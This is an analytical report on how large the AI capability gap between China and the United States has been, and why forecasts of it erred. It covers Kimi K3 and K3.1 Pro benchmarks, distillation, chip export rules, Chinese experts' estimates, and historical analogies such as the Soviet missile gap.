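Some critics suspected that K3's scores exaggerated its ability. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that K3 was brittle in a way that suggested "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to do well on popular tests. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but thezvi also expected K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practice. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compared distillation to teaching students to pass tests, although she attributed much of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and money.

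Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company reports and government documents on distillation for an article that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used the examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

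The documents show that distillation had become common in China, but their examples involve models much smaller than K3, so they cannot show how much Moonshot gained from it. The researchers in Shanghai also warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave Chinese developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

A US official told Reuters that Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

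### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the next American models

On October 23, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index and ranked fourth (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *Aufholjagd* (Schock, 2026), published on the German site SmartHome Kompass, reported that K3 now scored 44 on the same index and the leading Claude model, Opus 5.5, scored 58. K3, which had prompted talk in July that the US lead had vanished, was thus 14 points behind by October, while K3.1 Pro was three points behind.

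*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro also scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was still working on GPT-6 when K3 came out, so Moonshot passed it on this index within about three months. This result was stronger than K3's in July and supports the view that China could follow new American releases quickly, at least on the tasks this index covers.

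The price advantage had become less clear. K3.1 Pro cost a third less per token than K3, but it used 150 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. Its average cost per task was $2.11, more than twice K3's in July. Artificial Analysis had probably changed some of the tests since July, so the two costs are only roughly comparable.

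OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then released GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and new Gemini 4 models. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro at 46 to 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 to 12 behind the leading closed models. K3.1 Pro's score had fallen by eight or nine points since October, most likely because Artificial Analysis had revised the index. The gap had previously been three points, and part of the increase could therefore come from harder tests rather than better American models.

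On either version of the index, the best American models were ahead of K3.1 Pro, so the July claim that China had erased the American lead was still inaccurate in December. Fedasiuk's claim that the gap was a matter of "weeks" is harder to check from a gap in points. On the October scale, Moonshot had gained 11 points in 14 weeks, which suggests that the gap was a matter of months. EconoTimes also cited another measure, the Progress Index, on which K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model. That is longer than Fedasiuk's estimate but shorter than most of the spring estimates.

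### The November rule and the delays

Despite the export controls, Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips in other countries. The New York Times reported, for example, that one company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Malaysia. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 uses license requirements to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of this overseas compute.

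A week later Reuters reported on the possible effects, in an article published as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its sources were people familiar with the companies' plans, who spoke anonymously:

- Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters. One source said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay, and that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.
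- Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expected this to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas compute.

The account of GLM-5.5 is some of the best evidence that distillation mattered. If blocking it slowed Z.ai down, Z.ai must have been benefiting from it. But the account comes from one anonymous source, who said the safeguards were only part of the cause of the slowdown, and it concerns Z.ai rather than Moonshot.

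Moonshot reportedly depended on overseas compute as well as chips inside China, which also helps explain how K3 got so close when many people thought Chinese companies had too few chips. Even so, Moonshot was short of compute after K3's release, and within days it stopped accepting new subscribers to preserve capacity for existing ones.

The new rule was already affecting the chip rental market by late November. Data centers in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300, an advanced chip, had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. The drop is consistent with lower Chinese demand, but it may have had other causes.

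Delays to major releases would not stop all progress. K3.1 Pro came just over three months after K3 because Moonshot trained an existing model further instead of building a new one. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on November 23, is also based on an existing model, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

A longer wait between major models could still widen the gap considerably. If Moonshot were the only Chinese company near the frontier, an extra six months between its releases could increase the peak lag in Epoch AI's measure by as much as six months. But Alibaba, DeepSeek or another company might release a better model first, unless the rule slowed all of them.

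### Forecasts too new to judge

Several forecasts made in July and November 2026 were not yet due in early December. The blogger scaling01's dates in the table are central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets where scaling01 gave them. Mythos Preview is the restricted model Anthropic announced in April. Scaling01 estimated its score on Epoch AI's index at 161.

| Forecast | Source | Due |
|---|---|---|
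| Moonshot matches Mythos Preview's score | scaling01 | December 23, 2026 (November 7 to February 22) |
| Z.ai matches Mythos Preview's score | scaling01 | December 31, 2026 (October 24 to April 21) |
| A Chinese open-weight model equals Mythos | Rob Lee, SANS Institute | End of 2026 |
| Moonshot overtakes Anthropic on Artificial Analysis's index | scaling01 | February 2027 |
| China's best models match Mythos Preview's score | scaling01 | March 7, 2027 (December 28 to June 18) |
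| China's best models overtake America's on Artificial Analysis's index | scaling01 | Late 2027 |
| GLM-5.5 slips into 2027 | Reuters' source | January 2027 |
| Moonshot takes a year or more between major releases | Reuters' sources | July 2027 |

Rob Lee, the chief AI officer of a cybersecurity training company, told The Washington Post in July that "we know" a Chinese open-weight model would equal Mythos by the end of the year. At the time, K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking, so Lee's certainty was unjustified. His forecast could still come true, since Franzen's article lists security work among K3.1 Pro's strengths.

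Scaling01's forecasts are more careful but inconsistent. They predict that Moonshot, a Chinese company, will match Mythos Preview in December 2026, but that China as a whole will not do so until March 2027. The dates differ because one trend line follows Moonshot's recent models and the other follows the best Chinese model at each point. The long-term forecast also depends on the index used. China's trend line overtakes that of the United States in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, but never does on Epoch AI's. All these projections date from July and assume that earlier trends will continue, which the November rule makes less likely.

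The forecast about Moonshot may never be testable, because it applies only if the company loses all its overseas compute. At its usual pace, Moonshot would release its next major model in about January 2027. A release then would suggest it still had enough compute, but a delay could have causes other than a compute shortage, such as safeguards against distillation.

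## What Chinese developers and officials said about the gap

The Chinese government's new AI plan, which Eric Schmidt warned Americans about in November 2017, also listed things that China could not yet do. Chinese officials, professors and executives have kept admitting such weaknesses, often while also claiming success. After ChatGPT came out, some of them also estimated the gap in months or years, and those estimates can be compared with American ones.

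### The 2017 plan and the Tsinghua report

The State Council wrote in 2017 that China as a whole was still behind the developed countries in AI. According to DigiChina's translation, it said China lacked major original results in areas including basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and software, and had far too few top AI specialists.

The Wuzhen Institute, a think tank with government connections, also wrote in January 2018 that China trailed the United States on most AI indicators, including private investment and patents, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*.

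Six months later, a Tsinghua University report ranked China first in both investment and patents. It also ranked China first in the number of AI papers and in citations to them, according to *China’s AI industry gets the most funding, but lags the US* (Deng, 2018). The two Chinese institutions had reached opposite conclusions on investment and patents, probably because they counted differently.

The Tsinghua researchers found that China trailed the United States in AI companies, with 1,011 to America's 2,028, according to China IP News' *China Busiest in Mapping AI Patents*. Synced's *New report says Chinese AI is rich in funding* (2018) reported that China had 18,232 AI specialists, but that fewer than 1,000 of them ranked highly by their papers and citations, about a fifth of the American number. China's shortage of top researchers was a better predictor of who would build the first powerful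 language models than its first places in funding, papers and patents.

### The study that Peking University withdrew

On January 30, 2022, a Peking University institute posted an eight-page summary of a study on "decoupling", the breaking of technological ties between China and the United States. Wang Jisi, a prominent Chinese specialist on the United States, oversaw the study. It found that the United States led in AI chips and algorithms, while China was strong in computer vision and in face and speech recognition, according to *A Beijing think tank offered a frank review of China’s technological weaknesses* (Normile, 2022). Robert Work had described similar strengths for each country at the Pentagon nine months earlier.

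Wang's team also considered information technology and aerospace. They concluded that China was behind the United States in most fields, level with it in a few and ahead of it in very few, and that China would probably lose more from decoupling.

A Peking University paper reported that 88% of the Chinese students who went to the United States to study AI took jobs there and 10% returned, according to The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China's tech deficiencies get deleted?*. MacroPolo had reported the same 88% two years earlier, so the paper's figure may not be independent evidence.

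The summary soon disappeared from the messaging app WeChat, where readers that Friday saw a notice that the author had deleted it, according to South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. The institute gave no reason. Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese science policy at Duke University, told Normile that the removal was probably political, because Peking University is not supposed to report that China is vulnerable. In The China Project's view, the main problem was that the study raised doubts about whether China could find its own technological path without the United States.

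Admitting weakness cannot have been the whole problem, since the State Council had done so itself. In *The Coming Technology Picture*, an English article from January 2023, Wang (2023) again wrote that China trailed in most areas, was level in a few and led in very few. He did not repeat the finding that China would lose more from decoupling, which may have been more sensitive. Officials may also have cared less about an article in English.

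Wang was too optimistic about AI models. He wrote that, because of open-source software, the gaps in models and algorithms were limited and none were "generational". ChatGPT had come out seven weeks earlier, but he did not mention language models. The first Chinese model to match the one behind ChatGPT came out in November 2023.

### Estimates from Tsai and Lee

In a podcast published on April 3, 2024, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that China was two years behind the United States in AI (Le, 2024, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*). He said that American chip restrictions had "definitely affected" Alibaba and other Chinese companies, but he expected China to make its own advanced chips in the long run.

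The estimate of a two-year gap was too high. GPT-4, the oldest American model that no Chinese model had matched on the Epoch Capabilities Index, was then less than 13 months old. DeepSeek's V2 matched it in May.

Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI gave estimates of the gap more often than anyone else. The table draws on Fortune (2024), NBC New York, TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024), The News International's *China's AI gap with US shrinks to three months* and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (2026).

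| Date | Lee's estimate of the lag | What he was comparing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Under 12 months | 01.AI and companies such as OpenAI |
| September 2024 | Six to nine months | The top Chinese and American language models |
| October 2024 | Five months | 01.AI's new model and OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| March 2025 | Three months | Some core technologies; China ahead in other areas |
| November 2026 | Six to 12 months | Chinese open-weight models and the biggest American developers |

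Lee's figure for March 2024 was slightly too low and Tsai's was too high, because GPT-4 had been out for just over a year. According to Fortune, Lee also said that 01.AI had started eight years behind. He may have meant OpenAI's head start as a company, since no model from 2015 resembled ChatGPT.

The five-month figure came from the launch of 01.AI's Yi-Lightning in October 2024, when it had overtaken OpenAI's May version of GPT-4o on Chatbot Arena. The dates are right, but a launch-day comparison favors the new model, and OpenAI had already released the stronger o1-preview in September.

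Lee was more cautious when TMTPost asked how the gap could shrink further. He did not predict that it would, because 01.AI had trained its model on 2,000 GPUs while others were using 100,000. He thought staying about six months behind would be a good result, and said friends abroad expected China to fall three, five or even ten years behind.

That was his most accurate forecast, since it is close to the long-run average on Epoch AI's index. His three-month estimate, made two months after R1 came out, was too optimistic for models in general, although he limited it to some technologies. He credited DeepSeek with finding more efficient ways to use chips and algorithms, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025).

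### Liang's gap between originality and imitation

In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but that "the real gap is between originality and imitation", in the translation by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). He said China would always be a follower unless that changed.

Liang blamed a lack of confidence rather than a lack of money. Chinese investors and large companies had thought the gap was too wide to close and advised developers to stick to applications, according to a translated excerpt published by the Australian university UTS (2025).

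His distinction explains how China's lag could shrink without China ever taking the lead. A developer that reproduces each American advance in three months is close behind but still has to wait for the next one. R1 fits this description fairly well because it followed OpenAI's o1.

In an interview translated by CSET, the Chinese neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo similarly described R1 as very fast development "from 1 to 100" rather than a breakthrough "from 0 to 1" like the transformer. Unlike Liang, he thought that progress "from 1 to 100" might matter more.

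According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for an "independent, controllable" system of basic AI hardware and software, which implies that China did not yet have one. In 2017, the State Council had already listed high-end chips and software among China's weaknesses.

### The Beijing meeting of January 2026

On January 10, 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing. The speakers included Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and a Tsinghua professor; Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models; Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent; and Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive. DeepSeek did not attend. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a shortened translation of the transcript, is the fullest account in English.

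Tang gave the best-known warning in his opening talk. He said China's recent open-weight releases might lead people to think Chinese models had overtaken American ones, but that the gap "might still be widening" because most American models were closed. He said Chinese developers were releasing open models and feeling good about themselves.

eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports his reasoning slightly differently, quoting him as saying that American companies had many models they had not released. This is a stronger argument, because outsiders can test a closed model once it is on sale, but not an unreleased one.

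The lag between released models did not grow over the next six months. On Epoch AI's index, it fell from eight months in mid-December 2025 to about five in April 2026. But Tang was right that public comparisons could miss the best American models, such as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the gap between internal models was widening in January.

Later, the moderator of a panel discussion asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao said the probability was "quite high", because China could quickly reproduce anything that others discovered and often improved on it, as it had with electric cars. But he said China lacked the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips, business customers willing to pay for software, and above all people willing to take big risks on new ideas.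 Chinese researchers could work out a proven method within months, he said, but few would explore a problem that might have no solution.

Lin called it a "dangerous question". He said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times "ours". OpenAI and others spent much of their compute on research for next-generation models, whereas his team used most of its compute just to meet existing demand. When the moderator pressed him for a number, he said 20% and added that this was already very optimistic.

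News reports made the meeting sound gloomier than it was. eWeek attributed odds of "less than 20%" to researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and startups. In ChinaTalk's translation, only Lin gave a number, exactly 20%, and Tencent's Yao disagreed with him. Yang Qiang, a professor in Hong Kong, was also fairly optimistic, noting that China had caught up quickly on the internet, where apps such as WeChat became world leaders.

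Lin's range for compute is too high if he was comparing the two countries. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 imply that the United States had six or seven times as much compute as China. A summary beside Caixin Global's *The US-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026) puts the American share at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, a ratio of five. But Lin may have been comparing Alibaba's team with OpenAI, and that difference could be much larger.

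The period covered by his 20% estimate ends between January 2029 and January 2031, and a single outcome could not prove the estimate wrong. It is close to Recorded Future's forecast that China would remain second until 2030, and far more cautious than Jensen Huang's prediction that China would win.

Yao also thought Chinese developers cared too much about rankings when judging themselves. He said Anthropic's Claude might not top the programming benchmarks, but everyone knew it was among the most useful models. His criticism fits Epoch AI's evidence that open-weight models do relatively worse on private tests.

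### DeepSeek's reports and the response to Kimi K3

DeepSeek estimated its own lag when it released V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) stated that the model fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested a lag of about three to six months. That estimate was longer than the two months suggested by DeepSeek's benchmark scores, but shorter than the eight months CAISI measured.

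State media were more confident. After a Stanford HAI report described the performance gap as "effectively closed", Cheng (2026) wrote in the April China Daily article *Report affirms China's AI rise* that the report signaled the end of the long-assumed American lead. But Cheng also reported that the best American model was still slightly ahead.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, China Daily's *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) stated that the model ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index. That description was more accurate than the Axios headline saying the American lead had been erased.

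In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's small new model was "substantially closing the gap" with the best closed models on agent tasks. The model solved 74.2% of the tasks on one software engineering benchmark, compared with 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These differences are too small to show that it was better, but a near tie with a model released two months earlier is still impressive.

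An October article in China Daily quoted three prominent Chinese experts:

- Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's AI industry institute, said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and that the gap had since narrowed to two to three months.
- Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a government research academy, called Chinese models "broadly comparable" with the best foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker in difficult reasoning, tool use and original innovation. He added that Chinese AI chips often use incompatible software, so developers waste time adapting their models.
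- Tang said that China still had to catch up in high-end chips, the basic design of AI systems and the wider technology ecosystem, and that it needed more breakthroughs of its own.

Zhang's account overstates DeepSeek's effect. The lag on Epoch AI's index peaked at 14 months, and almost a year after R1 was released it was still eight months. His figure of two to three months is close to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag on the Progress Index, but most other measurements are longer.

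Yu and Tang named much the same weaknesses as the State Council had in 2017, although Chinese models had improved greatly since then. In November 2026 Lee agreed that the United States was "way ahead" in breakthroughs.

### Chinese and American estimates compared

Before ChatGPT, the most prominent Chinese institutions were often more modest about China's AI than the Americans who warned about it. The State Council plan that Schmidt summarized as a schedule for overtaking the United States also listed China's weaknesses. The table compares later estimates from roughly the same dates.

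| Period | Chinese estimate | American estimate | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2024 | Tsai: two years | Schmidt: two or three years | 13–14 months |
| September–November 2024 | Lee: six to nine months, then five | Schmidt: caught up or very close | About five to nine months |
| January–March 2025 | Lee: three months in some areas | Sacks: three to six months | Four months (from o1's first scores to R1) |
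| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek: three to six months | Bessent: three to six months; Mahmood: about seven | Five months (Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6); eight (CAISI, V4 Pro) |
| July 2026 | Moonshot: K3 "still trails" | Fedasiuk: a matter of weeks | Four to five months (estimated score) |
| October–November 2026 | Zhang: two to three months; Lee: six to 12 | Ahmed: up to nine | About three months (Progress Index) |

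Bessent's figure comes from Cheng's article. The last American figure comes from Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, on the American site Tom's Hardware.

In 2024, the Chinese estimates of the gap were more accurate than the American ones. Tsai overestimated the lag by less than Schmidt did a month later, and Lee was about right in the fall, when Schmidt said China had caught up or nearly caught up. Moonshot's description of K3 was also more accurate than Fedasiuk's. In early 2025 and the spring of 2026, the two sides were about equally accurate, and by the fall of 2026 Lee and Zhang disagreed with each other more than either disagreed with Ahmed.

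The sample is small, and the 2024 result depends heavily on Schmidt, who went from one extreme to the other. The two sides were also not fully independent, since Toner and colleagues, for example, had taken their 2023 estimate from Chinese researchers.

### Reasons to sound modest or confident

A shortage of chips gave Chinese developers a reason to sound modest in January 2026. Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, but Beijing had reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cites one analyst who suggested that the speakers at the Beijing meeting were lobbying their own government to allow the purchases. That may have encouraged Lin to stress how little compute he had, but Epoch AI's figures support his account, since they also show a large American advantage.

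Fear of sanctions is another possible motive. Washington was already accusing Chinese developers of distillation, and a company that boasted of beating American models might have drawn more of its attention. There is no direct evidence that this influenced Moonshot, and its description of K3 agreed with independent tests.

Tsai's motives are harder to judge. His interviewer ran Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned almost 2% of Alibaba, a stake worth $3.5 billion, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Alibaba co-founder and Chair* (2024). A chairman talking to a large shareholder would normally want to sound confident. But blaming American chip rules could also make the lag look less like Alibaba's fault.

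Other companies had a clearer reason to sound confident, because they had investors to impress. Lee announced his five-month figure while selling a new model and denying rumors that Chinese startups like his had given up training their own models. Within days of K3's release, Moonshot was seeking its shareholders' approval for a Hong Kong listing, China Daily reported. Liang had less need to impress investors because, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek had no plans to raise money.

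National prestige probably matters most in state media and at public institutions. The deletion of the Peking University study suggests that some frank Chinese assessments are never published or are soon taken down, so published opinion may be more optimistic than private opinion. Admitting weakness seems safer when it supports a call for greater effort, as it did in the State Council's plan.

Tang's January warning that China might be falling further behind deserves extra weight because it went against his financial interest. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) notes that he had just taken Zhipu public in Hong Kong. The company's new shareholders were unlikely to welcome such a warning.

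## Why the assessments erred in both directions

The best-known forecasts of the late 2010s overrated China's AI. Many people underrated it after ChatGPT came out, and some overrated it again after DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. A steady prejudice for or against China would have produced errors in only one direction, so it cannot be the main explanation.

### Indicators that did not track the models

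Analysts who judged by paper counts, startup funding or face recognition results mostly overrated China, which was strong in all three while American companies were building the first large language models. Other indirect measures made China look weaker than it was. Its shortage of chips in 2023 and its low private funding in 2025 both suggested that it was many years behind.

Compute figures can miss part of what Chinese developers use, because analysts often count chips by owner or location. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, for example, may not count toward China's total. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese companies still train frontier models largely on advanced foreign chips that they access through offshore partners.

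Which country appears to lead in AI research can depend on whether an assessment counts journal articles or conference papers. Ding (2023), in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, told a congressional commission that claims of a Chinese lead in elite AI research tended to rely on journal articles. AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, where the United States had more papers and more citations throughout the 2010s.

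Robert Work's 2021 scorecard also relied on indirect measures, but he correctly put the United States ahead because he gave most weight to talent, chips and algorithms. His scorecard could not show how many months ahead the United States was, which was what people argued about after 2022.

### New technologies and single launches

Much of the early praise for Chinese AI was accurate about computer vision, but it was a mistake to expect the same ranking after the technology changed. That mistake leads people to overrate whichever country was strong in the old technology, in this case China.

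A new technology does not always change the ranking, though. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a new kind of model that reasoned step by step before answering, and DeepSeek matched it with R1 about four months later. DeepSeek could build R1 on a language model it already had, whereas a face recognition company that wanted to compete with ChatGPT in 2022 had to start almost from the beginning.

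Single launches have misled people in both directions. Baidu's prerecorded demonstration of ERNIE Bot made Chinese developers look hopeless, while R1 and K3 made them look level with the Americans. The lag is shortest when a strong Chinese model comes out, so commentators who paid attention only at those times mistook an unusually short lag for the normal one.

ChatGPT is a counterexample, since people who took that single launch as a sign of a lasting American lead in language models were right. But there was also older evidence for that lead, as OpenAI had been ahead since GPT-3 in 2020.

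### Models that outsiders could not test

Comparisons of released models can make China look closer to the United States than it is, as they did when DeepSeek's R1 came out and OpenAI had not yet released o3, a much better model.

However, hidden models do not explain the worst mistakes. When Axios announced that K3 had erased the American lead, two higher-ranked American models were already available. Hidden models also do not explain why observers in 2023 overestimated how long China would need to catch up.

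### Warnings that people acted on

A forecast can turn out wrong because people acted on it. This may be true of the 2021 warning from Schmidt and Work's commission, which recommended export controls that the government later adopted in a broader form. If the controls worked, the warning will look more alarmist than it was.

The controls seem to have both hindered and helped Chinese AI development, though nobody can observe what would have happened without them. At the Shanghai conference, practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the best, which is a serious handicap. But Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in Costigan and Webster's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, that the controls were pushing China toward policies for using its compute more efficiently. Kyle Chan told The Wire China that Chinese developers were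 getting more out of "much less compute" and still keeping pace.

This defense does not work for the forecasters of 2017 to 2019, because American companies had taken the lead in language models more than two years before the broad export controls of October 2022.

### Ding's argument about invention and use

Jeffrey Ding believes analysts pay too much attention to who invents a technology and too little to "diffusion", his term for how widely it spreads through a country's economy. In his view, countries pull ahead economically when they spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, across most industries.

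Ding cites the Soviet Union as a warning. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national income on research than any other country, and American officials worried that it produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. Yet the CIA had concluded in 1969 that no major branch of Soviet industry used technology as advanced, on average, as that of the United States or Western Europe, according to Ding's essay *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024).

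To see whether China had the same weakness, Ding divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into innovation and diffusion. For example, the quality of a country's top three universities counted toward innovation, and links between businesses and universities counted toward diffusion. He averaged each country's world rank in each group. The table also includes two of his other measures.

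| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank, innovation indicators | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank, diffusion indicators | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Rank for access to and use of information technology, 2017 | 83 | 16 |
| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |

China ranked almost level with the United States in innovation but 20 places behind in diffusion. Both countries ranked lower in diffusion than in innovation, China by 33 places and the United States by 15, so the United States has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

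Some of Ding's evidence is old or indirect. He was still using the 2017 ranking in September 2024. The university count is meant to show how many places can train ordinary AI engineers, but it relies on research papers, the kind of indicator he distrusts, and ignores how many students each university has. He also listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. China's large lead in installing factory robots is evidence against that, at least before adjusting for the size of the workforce.

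Other scholars raised broader objections in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of Ding's book. Daniel Drezner pointed out that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and that the economic effects may take decades to appear. David Kang thought Japan had failed to overtake the United States mainly because it had far fewer people. China has four times the American population, so its economy could match America's in size with a quarter of the output per person.

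Ding replied that power depends on efficiency as well as size. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. China's total output is now around 65% of the American level. By that standard, Japan was a more serious challenger than China is now, and it still fell back.

Ding's argument concerns economic growth over decades, so it explains few of the errors about AI models. Kai-Fu Lee valued the use of AI above its invention, which is the opposite of the mistake Ding criticizes. Ding's description of China as "very much a fast follower", in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), has held up better. A month after he said it, DeepSeek released R1, which followed OpenAI's o1.

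### The complaint about an American yardstick

Some people object that Americans judge China by a contest it is not mainly trying to win. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the Chinese professor Gong Ke said that China's AI Plus plan of August 2025 does not mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). He said the government cares more about adoption, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026) reports that the plan aims for 70% use of AI agents and similar tools by 2027 and over 90% by 2030.

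The complaint is fair when someone uses a model ranking to decide which country leads in AI as a whole. It is weaker when the claim is only about the models, because Chinese developers judge their own models the same way. Moonshot compared K3 with Fable 5 and Sol, and DeepSeek compared R1 with o1.

Gong and Ding both think adoption deserves more attention, but it isn't clear which country would look better if assessments paid more attention to it, because estimates of Chinese use differ widely. Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese use AI tools (THE Journal, *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist*, 2026). The Chinese figure comes to about 150 million people. An official Chinese agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025), which is more than a third of the whole population.

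The Microsoft estimate relies partly on data from Windows computers, so it could miss many people who use Chinese apps on their phones. Microsoft adjusts for other devices, but Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimate's coverage of parts of China is limited. The large number of users in the Chinese count may mean only that chatbots are popular, not that AI has made businesses more productive, as Taipei Times pointed out.

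Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the AI Plus plan to fall short because Chinese venture capital had become scarce. Funding has been a poor predictor of the quality of Chinese models, but it may matter more for AI Plus, because many small companies would have to build and sell the applications.

### The missile gap of 1957–1961

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets were far ahead in missiles. Late that year, the CIA expected them to have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and Air Force intelligence expected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

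The table compares a later forecast, which American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960, with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have. The figures come from Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agencies' joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
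| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The analysts had evidence of test flights but had found no operational launch site outside the test range. Soviet secrecy kept them from learning more, and the country's leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass production. For years the agencies had also estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and politicians treated that figure as the number it would build. The Pentagon began to give a probable number in January 1960, but the forecast in the table was still far too high.

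Satellites settled the question. The first fully successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights over the Soviet Union. Finding no missiles at one site proved little, so analysts had to check nearly every place where missiles might be. They sharply cut their estimates of Soviet missile numbers in September 1961.

Errors about Chinese AI models have been much smaller than those about Soviet missiles. Estimates in 2023 and 2024 that China was two or three years behind were about twice the measured lag. The error was limited partly because anyone could download the leading Chinese models and test them. Secrecy led Americans to overestimate the number of Soviet missiles, but in AI it tends to make people underestimate American capabilities, because they leave unreleased American models out of their comparisons. Military AI is closer to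 the missile case in 1960, because outsiders know roughly what each side wants to build but very little about what works.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 the Japanese government started a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and understand speech. A 1989 *Los Angeles Times* article, *"Fifth-Generation Computer" Makes U.S. Debut*, described it as a multibillion-dollar effort comparable to the Moon landing. It actually cost 54 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

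The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a book that the United States would fall behind without an effort similar to Japan's. American companies set up a joint research organization in Texas, and the Defense Department began a large program, partly in response to Japan. By 1992 the Japanese project had missed many of its goals, and the Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone. The computer industry had moved in another direction, according to a New York Times report that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

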